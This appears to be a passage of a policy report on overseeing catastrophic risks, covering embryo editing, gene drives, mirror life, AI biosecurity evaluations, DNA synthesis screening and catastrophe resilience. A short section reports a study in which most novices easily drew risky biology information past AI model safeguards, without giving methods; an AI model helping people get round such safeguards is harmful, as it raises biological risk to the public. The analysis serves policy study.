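In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the DNA of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. The embryos were not infected, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent the fathers' HIV from reaching a child. The girls and their descendants would bear any harm from the editing, and none of them could consent to it. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, finding that his team had forged ethical review papers.

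Three years before He Jiankui's announcement, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a halt to heritable human genome editing. Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015) records the committee's warning that tampering with hereditary traits could lead to eugenics. The committee could not enforce a halt. Scientists who already had doubts may have listened, but He Jiankui went ahead, and China did not make implanting edited embryos a crime until 2021.

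In 1990, the British Parliament created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and wrote the main limits on embryo research and treatment into law. Researchers may not keep an embryo growing for more than 14 days, and clinics may not implant one with edited nuclear DNA. The authority licenses each clinic and research project within those limits. In 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos to study early development, on condition that nobody implanted them.

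Parliament can also change the limits. In 2015 it permitted mitochondrial donation, in which a child inherits a small amount of DNA from a third person and so avoids a serious disease. The authority decides whether each patient may have the treatment. Its chair cannot be a doctor, so that the profession it regulates does not run it.

The British model is much stronger than a funding rule because the law applies no matter who pays for the work. Elected politicians decide what nobody may do and specialists decide individual cases, whereas the American policy combines these two jobs. A government could regulate the most dangerous biology in the same way, by banning a short list of activities in law and requiring licences for the rest.

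### Gene drives

Gene drives, which can spread through a wild population, raise safety and ethical questions that are hard to separate. Their spread into the wild would be an accident in laboratory research but is the purpose of a field release. American safety rules do not cover both situations. NIH's draft rules would require a committee reviewing gene drive research to include a biosafety officer and someone who can assess ecological risk, but they cover only laboratory work, so a field release would need a different reviewer.

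The ethical difficulty with releasing gene-drive mosquitoes is consent. Unlike a patient offered a treatment, a person living near the release site can't refuse them, and neither can a neighboring country if they spread across the border. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a gene drive could safely suppress the mosquitoes that carry it, waiting for everyone's agreement would mean more deaths.

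In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, voted in Abu Dhabi on whether to call for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. The motion, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), described such engineering as irreversible and appealed to the precautionary principle, which favours protective action before there is scientific certainty about a harm. GMWatch, which opposes the technology, reports in *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) that the motion lost by one vote.

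Members instead adopted a policy on synthetic biology, with 88% in favour, according to *Innovation wins* (2025) by the pro-technology group Revive & Restore. IUCN (2025) called on everyone in the organisation to follow the policy, but IUCN cannot stop a government from releasing a gene drive. The closeness of the other vote is probably more informative, because all the voters wanted to protect nature and about half still thought a release should be ruled out for now because it could not be reversed.

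### Mirror life

Experts agree much more about mirror bacteria, the hypothetical mirror-image microbes that immune systems might fail to recognise. In December 2024, 38 scientists published an analysis of the risks and said that nobody should create such bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that several scientists who now oppose creating them had previously worked towards doing so, and that Germany's official biosafety committee examined the analysis and supported its main findings.

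There are safety, security and ethical objections to creating mirror life. Containment is a poor defence, because a single failure might be impossible to reverse. A hostile state or group could misuse the organisms. There is also little benefit to justify these risks. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits "beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions", since chemists could make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

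It is hard to decide where this research should stop. Mirror molecules may make good drugs and are not a focus of concern for WHO, but some of the same work could bring a mirror organism closer. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science foundation, wants a few clear, narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow prohibition is easier to enforce and leaves drug research alone, but if it covers only the finished organism, it may not apply until scientists have already completed the difficult steps.

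The American policy of July 2026 takes the narrow approach. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research that agencies may not fund, but doesn't mention the earlier steps. Huxiu reports that even this divided scientists, some of whom thought it too soon for a ban. No government had passed a law against the work by September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment recommends starting with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation. ECOticias reports that two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't fund attempts to create mirror organisms.

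WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that this ability was growing. There is probably still time to start with voluntary commitments, but He Jiankui's experiment is a reason not to rely on them alone.

### Which ethical questions belong in the remit

People who care about bioethics have good reason to be wary of a body for existential risk. Such a body would naturally rank problems by how many people they might kill. He Jiankui's experiment would rank very low, since it involved three children and no known deaths. Staff would spend little time on consent, fairness and human dignity, and officials might come to see them as causes of delay.

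In 2021, researchers in London deliberately infected 36 healthy young volunteers with Covid-19 to study the disease. An office that only counted expected deaths would have no objection in principle to infecting people who had not volunteered, if that produced a vaccine sooner, but bioethicists would object. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) describes UNESCO's bioethics declaration, under which an individual's interests and welfare take priority over the sole interest of science or society.

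There are already signs of how ethics could lose influence inside a security-minded body. Ethics is one of 13 fields of expertise that the American policy lists for its national review board. Sundaram finds that pathogen researchers have engaged little with wider ethical questions, and that outsiders have usually had to raise concerns about safety and security.

Supporters of including ethical review can answer that a powerful body needs it more than a weak one. A body that can stop research, keep secrets and act in emergencies needs the public to accept its decisions. People are more likely to do so if they know the body is not allowed to sacrifice them for a better overall outcome. Ethical limits would also guard against the body's mistakes. A rule against experimenting on people without consent applies even if the body's estimate of expected deaths is wrong by a factor of ten.

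Legitimacy has practical value too, though ethical review doesn't guarantee it. Target Malaria, a research project that hopes eventually to use gene drives, spent years seeking the agreement of villages in Burkina Faso. The country's military government shut down its work there anyway in August 2025, shortly after the project released genetically modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. Still, the project seems unlikely to have lasted as long as it did without the villages' consent.

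A sensible remit would include only ethical questions about exposing many people to a danger they can't refuse and nobody can undo. That covers gene drives, mirror life and the most dangerous pathogen research, but not consent to medical treatment or most questions about embryos. Heritable edits are also irreversible for the descendants who inherit them, but they would spread through families over generations, which would give legislators time to respond.

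There is also a political reason to leave embryos out. British MPs disagree so deeply about the moral status of an embryo that they usually vote on such questions according to conscience rather than party. A catastrophe body that handled these questions would gain opponents who don't object to its work on pandemics.

The ethics reviewers should probably be independent of the body and have the power to refuse permission. If they were advisers on its staff, they would report to the people whose plans they might need to block.

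### What AI safety has borrowed from biology

AI researchers have openly copied biology. In 2017 they held their own meeting at Asilomar, which produced 23 principles for beneficial AI. From 2020 a leading AI conference required researchers to describe the wider impact of their work when they submitted a paper. Sundaram treats both as examples of a scientific community governing itself. But the conference requirement applied when the work was finished, whereas medical researchers must get ethical approval before starting a trial.

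| Idea | In biology | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution: acting before proof of harm | The 1974 pause, with no known injuries | Developers mostly continue unless tests reveal a problem |
| Proportionality: stricter rules for greater risks | Lighter review for low-risk experiments | Extra legal duties for the most capable models |
| Staged containment | Laboratory, then enclosed trials, then limited release | Internal use, then trusted partners, then general release |
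| Moratoria | Scientists observed pauses on recombinant DNA and bird flu | No leading developer observed the pause proposed in 2023 |
| Review before the work starts | Normal for publicly funded research | Rare; most testing comes after training |

Proportionality is the principle of bioengineering oversight that has carried over best to AI safety, and biosafety levels are the clearest example. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on them, which require tighter security and stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. In May 2025 it applied the third level for the first time, to a new model, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.

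The comparison fails in three ways. A laboratory usually knows roughly how dangerous a pathogen is before ordering it, whereas a developer has to train a model to learn what it can do. Biosafety levels are designed to contain a pathogen, but a developer wants millions of people to use its model, so the safeguards have to work while the public is using something dangerous. Government agencies publish the standards for biosafety levels, while Anthropic wrote its own standards and can change them.

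AI developers have not copied biology's rule for unfamiliar dangers. Under NIH's draft, a local committee must ask NIH what containment a novel organism needs, and may not approve the work until NIH answers. An equivalent for AI would require a developer to get an outside decision before training a model far more capable than any that testers had examined. This would be slower and would need officials able to make the decision, but the review would happen earlier, when stopping is still easy.

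Of the oversight methods carried over from bioengineering to AI, moratoria have worked least well. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies carried on. The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 belonged to a small community, had no products to sell and relied heavily on public grants. A conference also gave their pause a clear end. Frontier AI developers are privately funded and compete for customers, so a company that stops alone may fall behind.

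That difference in funding also limits what AI overseers can learn from the July 2026 policy. Its main sanction is withdrawing federal grants, which could ruin a university laboratory but would hardly affect a company with billions from investors. British-style licences would be a better model for AI because they bind private clinics as well as public ones.

Culture may provide some oversight where neither grant conditions nor licences apply. Sundaram interviewed people in community biology laboratories, where amateurs experiment outside universities, and found codes of ethics, interviews for new members and rules requiring people to work in pairs or groups. These safeguards depend on people wanting to belong to a laboratory. A determined person can buy equipment and work alone at home, just as they can run an open-weight AI model there.

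### UNESCO as an existing grouping

UNESCO already deals with the ethics of both biology and AI. Its 2005 declaration covers bioethics, and its member states adopted recommendations on the ethics of AI in 2021 and of neurotechnology, which includes devices that read or alter brain activity, in November 2025. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) describes the neurotechnology recommendation as closely linked to UNESCO's AI work. This suggests a benefit from grouping these fields under one remit, since officials who had worked out how to protect privacy and autonomy from one technology could reuse much of that thinking for the next.

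The grouping is loose, however. UNESCO has kept its International Bioethics Committee separate from its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. According to UNESCO, the two held public sessions in Paris on the same day in September 2025, along with a third body made up of governments. Specialists can therefore work in their own committee and still hear what the others are doing.

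UNESCO's bioethics committee has also taken up catastrophic risk without giving up its older concerns. UNESCO's outline for a report on synthetic biology puts precaution and the protection of future generations alongside justice, equity and solidarity. According to ECOticias, the committee later recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. This is mild evidence that attention to catastrophe need not displace concern for consent and justice. But UNESCO doesn't have to divide a budget between preventing deaths and protecting dignity, and a body that did would face much more pressure.

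It also has no inspectors and cannot license or stop an experiment. Governments decide whether to turn its declarations into law, and the committee's 2015 call for a halt to embryo editing shows how little protection there is when they don't. In July 2025 the United States announced it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. UNESCO addresses its recommendations to member states, so after that they will have even less influence in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

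## Where AI and biology need joint oversight

A biosafety committee reviews experiments at its own institution, and a funding agency reviews the ones it pays for. Neither would notice if an AI company released a model that could guide a beginner through dangerous work in biology. The release would raise biological risk even if the company owned no laboratory and the beginner lived in another country. The company's testers might spot the problem, but they do not control who can buy synthetic DNA or how quickly a health agency can develop a vaccine.

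The overlap between AI and biology is the strongest practical reason for a shared remit. People who test AI models and people who guard against engineered pathogens may need each other's information within days. By comparison, AI and asteroid specialists could go years without needing to speak to each other, even though both AI and asteroids could end civilisation.

### How much current models help

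AI models are very good at answering written questions about biology. It is less clear how much they help someone working at a laboratory bench.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who could use AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Both groups worked at a computer on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, and the group with AI was about four times as accurate. Experts using only the internet had scores for four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting risky information out of the models despite the safeguards.

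*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study by the research group Active Site, tested whether this advantage carries over to practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models or the internet alone for a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of the AI group completed the main series, against nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6.

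In mid-2025, AI had not turned beginners into competent virologists. That is only slightly reassuring, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who might need help with only one or two steps, and developers have since replaced the models it used with much more capable ones.

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, published by an international panel of experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Being unable to rule out this risk is weaker evidence than showing that the models would help. But officials often won't have anything better when a developer wants to release a model, because a laboratory trial takes months and needs biologists to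 run it, while a written test takes days.

General-purpose models are only part of the problem. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan for American biosecurity, deals separately with AI tools built for biology, the biological data used to train them, and orders for synthetic DNA. An AI institute would be well placed to test general-purpose models but would need help with the other three areas.

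### One test result and six handovers

Suppose an American developer gives government testers a new model three weeks before its release. The testers find that it meaningfully helps untrained people with dangerous biology, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. For the government to deal with this properly, the information has to pass between organisations at least six times.

| Handover | From | To | If it fails |
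|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models | The government learns of the danger after release, or never |
| 2 | AI testers | Biologists with security clearance | Nobody can tell a serious finding from a textbook answer |
| 3 | AI testers | Commerce Department officials who can restrict a release | The model goes out with weak safeguards, and nobody can recall it if it is open-weight |
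| 4 | Government | DNA suppliers | Suppliers go on checking orders without knowing what has changed |
| 5 | DNA suppliers | FBI | A suspicious order looks like a paperwork problem |
| 6 | AI testers | Health agencies and vaccine developers | They lose months of preparation |

The first handover is voluntary, because federal law imposes no general duty to share a model or report a bad result. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, said at a December 2025 hearing that the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards and reporting systems were adequate.

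At the third handover, officials have the means to act, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed, but no published rule about when to do so. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action as well as voluntary safeguards. In the invented case, a trigger might require the developer to hold back the model until its safeguards passed a second test. Without one, officials could easily spend the three weeks disagreeing about how to interpret the first test.

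The fourth handover should be easier than it looks because both sides work for the same agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under a new policy, NIST will also maintain the list of DNA sequences that suppliers must look for. The difficulty is warning private companies without telling them, or anyone they talk to, exactly what the model can do. NIST could often update the list without giving the reason.

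The sixth handover would probably happen last, although it is the most urgent. A developer can strengthen a safeguard in weeks and a supplier can update its software in days, but a new vaccine takes months at best. If each organisation waits for the previous one to finish, work on the vaccine starts last. Warning all of them on the first day would be much better, but it requires someone responsible for knowing whom to contact.

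By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the White House biosecurity team had as many as 30 members, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Staffing cuts early in Donald Trump's second term depleted the team's expertise, and by August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses an AI model's advice to make a pathogen still needs biological material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen orders by checking each one for dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. Screening works whichever model the customer consulted, including an open-weight model that no government can withdraw.

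Safeguards on AI models and screening by synthetic DNA suppliers back each other up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, specialists expected the two together to remove most of the epidemic risk that AI adds.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the security nonprofit NTI, sets out the main duties. Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers' identities and report suspicious orders. NIST will test suppliers with mock dangerous orders or similar challenges. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, which matters because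 a laboratory with its own machine doesn't need to order DNA from a supplier.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It arrived 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, a long delay given how quickly AI models improve.

The American biologists quoted in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, mostly welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST might not get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a determined person could split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules don't cover the many benchtop DNA synthesizers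 already in use, and that there are ways to alter DNA without ordering any. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, since these help against natural pandemics as well.

The biggest gap is that a company or individual without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. As NTI notes, suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take on the cost of screening.

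A Senate bill would close most of this gap. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding screening rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers to people in the United States. The rules would include random tests of suppliers and a system for detecting orders split among several suppliers. Courts could fine companies up to $750,000 and individuals up to $500,000 for violations.

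In some ways the bill is weaker than the November policy. It has no explicit duty to report suspicious orders to the police or to keep records, which the policy requires suppliers to keep for at least eight years. The bill also doesn't cover sales by American suppliers to customers abroad, which NTI wants Congress to add. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

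Section 6 of the bill is the most relevant to the question of a single body. It would give the president's science office 90 days to review every federal power over biosafety and biosecurity and plan how to make oversight more effective. The office would then have to tell Congress which powers to combine and whether that would require a new body. The bill's sponsors describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government works out a broader strategy.

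NTI has endorsed the bill, partly because it would consolidate a fragmented system. But the bill doesn't mention AI, and its review would cover only biosafety and biosecurity. The government could carry out everything in section 6 and still have no reliable way for AI testers to warn a health agency.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, but the bill had not passed by mid-November. NTI now wants the bill's sponsors to combine it with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation.

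Even a good law would leave gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hope that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. That could leave almost a fifth that don't, and an attacker needs only one. They therefore also want to keep it hard to find out which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

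### What Britain and the United States set up in 2026

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to use advanced AI against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will focus first on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

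The Cabinet Office announced the lab, but it will operate as an independent non-profit, supported by a scientific advisory committee. The government is modelling it on the AI Security Institute, which has enough freedom to recruit technical staff and move quickly. The announcement doesn't identify a minister who will answer for the lab's work.

In the invented case, the lab would be useful mainly at the last handover. Its announced work doesn't include testing models before release, and it has no power to require safeguards or regulate DNA suppliers. In Britain, testing remains with the AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million in the same package, according to ifeng's *英国投1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI等提供模型额度支持* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. The package also included £65 million for developing countermeasures against pathogens. Funding for both is welcome, but someone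 still has to connect the work on model testing with the work on countermeasures.

The American government set up a group that has more authority but less to do with biology. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

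The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

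That system could repair the first handover if it covers worrying test results as well as incidents. The commissioned report could help with the others, since the same advisers will look at biology and AI models together. But none of the four leaders runs a health or biology agency, and the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The force also has many other issues to settle in 120 days, and biosecurity could easily get only one chapter in a report.

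### A joint unit or a merger

A permanent joint unit is the smallest change that might fix the handovers. The AI testers, the health agency, the security services and the office responsible for DNA screening would each lend it a few staff and keep the rest. Those on loan would all be cleared to see the same secret results. The unit would have a legal duty to warn every relevant agency at once, and could order a short delay to a model's release when a test result met an agreed trigger.

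A full merger would put the AI and biosecurity bodies under one director. That director could order the vaccine team to act on a test result, whereas a joint unit could only ask. The director could also move money from testing models to developing vaccines if that would save more lives.

But a merger would fix only three of the six handovers. The others involve private companies: the developer has to tell the government, the government has to warn DNA suppliers, and the suppliers have to report suspicious orders. Reporting and screening laws would help more with those. Most of the merged body's work would also fall outside the overlap between AI and biology. AI testers spend much of their time on cyberattacks and loss of control, while health agencies deal with flu, food poisoning and other natural diseases.

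The agencies that lend staff to a joint unit can take them back, and the fate of the White House biosecurity team suggests how quickly a small group can lose its expertise. The unit would therefore need its own budget and a basis in law. It would also depend on other agencies to act on its warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat. If so, an agency might not be able to do much even with a prompt warning.

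That is a good reason to reform the biosecurity agencies, and perhaps to merge some of them, which section 6 of the Senate bill might lead to. It is a weaker reason to merge them with the AI testers. A joint unit with legal powers looks like the better first step for this overlap, because it would deal with the delays between agencies at much lower cost. The overlap also does little to justify a single body covering every existential risk, since it doesn't involve volcanoes or asteroids.

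### When AI developers pay for biosecurity

OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to two-thirds of the £300 million behind Britain's new AI biosecurity lab, although their products may add to the risk the lab is meant to reduce. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that neither company is contributing cash. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

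There are good reasons to accept. Developers restrict what their public models will do in biology, so a lab working on vaccines may need special access that only the developers can provide. It also seems fair for companies that profit from AI to pay for some of the protection against it.

Credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount of cash, because it can't use them to hire a virologist or buy a freezer. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value. If the lab builds its tools around one company's model, it will come to depend on that company. Its staff might then hesitate to say in public that the company's latest model had made an attack easier, even if nobody at the company asked them to keep quiet.

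The lab's narrow mission limits the damage, because a company's credits are much less likely to distort a search for new vaccines than a decision about whether that company may release a model. The government should therefore keep such decisions away from the lab and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the donors from its advisory committee. It could also publish the agreements, guarantee the lab's right to publish criticism, and fund enough computing for the lab to survive a donor's departure. A compulsory levy on AI developers would be better still, since a company couldn't threaten to withdraw it.

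Influence can also come without money. The heads of major AI companies and some of the industry's critics support an open letter, reproduced by HEAL Security, that urges American legislators to make DNA screening mandatory. The proposal is good, but AI companies give up very little by supporting it, because the duties would fall on DNA suppliers. Many of those suppliers also want a law, since it would make competitors who skip screening bear the same costs. Hopkins nonetheless warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator. AI companies would better show that they are willing to accept limits for the sake of biosecurity if they supported rules on their own models, such as a duty to report a dangerous test result before release.

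## Preparing for humanity to survive a catastrophe

Testing AI models and screening DNA orders are meant to prevent disasters. A remit for existential risk would also have to cover what happens if prevention fails, because a catastrophe that kills billions of people might not kill everyone. Survivors of a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a supereruption would need much the same things, starting with food, so a single body has more to offer in preparing for survival than in judging AI models.

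### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops it from growing into a global one. Resilience, in their narrow sense of the word, stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, because some people survive and can eventually recover. Against an engineered virus, prevention could mean DNA screening, response could mean quarantine and vaccines, and resilience could mean an island that the virus never reaches.

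Humanity dies out only if all three layers fail, so the probability of extinction from a given hazard is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If these were 10%, 20% and 5% for a hypothetical hazard, the chance of extinction would be their product, 0.1%.

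| Change | c | g | e | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Halve c | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Halve g | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Halve e | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Take one percentage point off c | 9% | 20% | 5% | 0.09% |
| Take one percentage point off g | 10% | 19% | 5% | 0.095% |
| Take one percentage point off e | 10% | 20% | 4% | 0.08% |

Halving any factor halves the total, but a cut of one percentage point does the most good where the factor is already small. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor a government can halve the most times with the money it has. A factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid impact causes worldwide damage almost at once, so g is close to 100% and there is little to gain from the response layer. The money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing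 food instead. When each layer has a decent chance of stopping a hazard, a large budget should cover all three because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out, though a small budget may do more good in a single layer.

The formula measures only the risk of extinction. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2%. Halving c or g cuts that to 1%, but halving e leaves it at 2%. A government that mainly wants to protect people alive today should therefore prefer to strengthen the first two layers, even if all three halvings cost the same.

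One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a small-scale example from the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion forced planes to taxi and take off along the same route. An office that watched only for terrorism, or only for runway accidents, would probably not have foreseen the collision.

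### Food, refuges and working governments

Most deaths after a nuclear war might come from hunger. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Such estimates depend on disputed models of nuclear winter. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower chance of nuclear winter and more success in feeding people than Rodriguez does, but he and Thornley still put the expected deaths in the billions.

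Stored food would not last long enough. At the end of a season, the world's grain stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's use, or less than four months' supply, and a large share is in China. Feeding people the grain that now goes to livestock would make the stocks last longer, but after that survivors would need food that can be produced with little or no sunlight. Researchers have proposed moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, making sugar from wood in converted paper mills, and growing protein-rich bacteria on natural gas.

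Seaweed is another candidate food. In a 2024 study, Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled its growth in tropical seas after a nuclear war. They found that within 9 to 14 months farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of human food demand, although much of the seaweed would have to go to animal feed and fuel because it contains too much iodine for people to live on. The main limit was how fast people could build the farms, and a war that wrecked ports and factories would slow construction. A government that prepared only food stocks or only new foods would therefore leave a gap of many months in the food supply.

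Some places would cope much better than others. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, the New Zealand researchers who studied national risk assessments, have also compared island nations as refuges. For an extreme pandemic, they ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. For a catastrophe that blocked sunlight, they identified islands that could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then compared those islands' energy supplies, manufacturing and other sources of resilience. The same three countries did well, along with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

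Boyd and Wilson then looked more closely at New Zealand and were less reassured. It exports so much food that it could probably feed its people even after terrible harvests. But it imports its refined fuel and many of the parts that keep its machinery running, so society could break down if trade ended, even with enough food. Ranking refuges on one quality can therefore mislead. The best refuges are also outside Britain and the United States, so a British or American body for existential risk could only encourage other governments to prepare.

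Purpose-built shelters are more controversial. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a disagreement between Karim Jebari and Nick Beckstead. Jebari proposes self-sufficient underground refuges that are continuously occupied. Beckstead thinks extra shelters would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection. His point is stronger for a fast pandemic than for years without harvests, because a submarine carries only a few months of food. Isolated peoples might survive longer, but they would have no particular reason to rebuild an industrial civilisation, and it would be unfair to rely on them to do so.

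Food is also useless if nobody can organise its distribution. FEMA has equipped 77 radio stations with backup transmitters and generators, and together these stations can reach more than 90% of the US population. People would need battery-powered radios to hear them. Officials can use shortwave radio to send each other messages without satellites or mobile networks. Small precautions also matter, such as keeping a paper copy of the plan for a power cut.

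Governments also have plans for their own survival, with lines of succession and alternative places to work. American rules have long required federal agencies to be able to maintain essential functions for 30 days. That would be enough for a hurricane or an attack on Washington, but a nuclear winter could last for years. A body for existential risk could usefully ask what each ministry would do if a catastrophe lasted longer than 30 days.

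Planning for survival is harder because private companies run most American infrastructure. Thomas, Shelton and colleagues (2026) write in *Civil Defense in the 21st Century*, a report for the research organisation CNA, that officials tend to give orders to companies in an emergency, although the government has no command over most of them. A global catastrophe could strike all fifty states, and the report's evidence from Hurricane Helene, which struck six in 2024, shows that the structures for sharing help between states could not meet the demands even then.

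### What American law already requires

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the federal government to plan for such a collapse. Under Section 824 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must add an annex on catastrophic incidents to each of the main federal emergency plans. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs and working with states, companies and charities. It must also promote "non-reliance on government relief" through measures such as public alerts at times of heightened danger and larger domestic supplies of essential goods.

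The assumptions are the most useful part. Officials must suppose that:

- several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water
- state, local and tribal governments are in equal trouble or can barely function
- the emergency has exceeded what those governments can handle under existing disaster law
- the armed forces are busy with a conflict or otherwise unable to help much

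Ordinary disaster plans rely on help from less damaged places, but these assumptions rule out most of those places. The assumptions also suit an all-hazards approach because they describe what has stopped working without specifying the cause. The section still directs officials to seek agreements with allies on relief goods, and Boyd and Wilson's rankings suggest that Australia and New Zealand would be good places to start.

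The duty has no deadline, so officials can also put off the exercise and the report to Congress that must follow it. The act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The original bill included a stronger check. According to the U.S. Senate committee's report, it would have required a judgement on whether the government's continuity plans were adequate for each risk. In the final act, the sections on the assessment and the annex do not require one.

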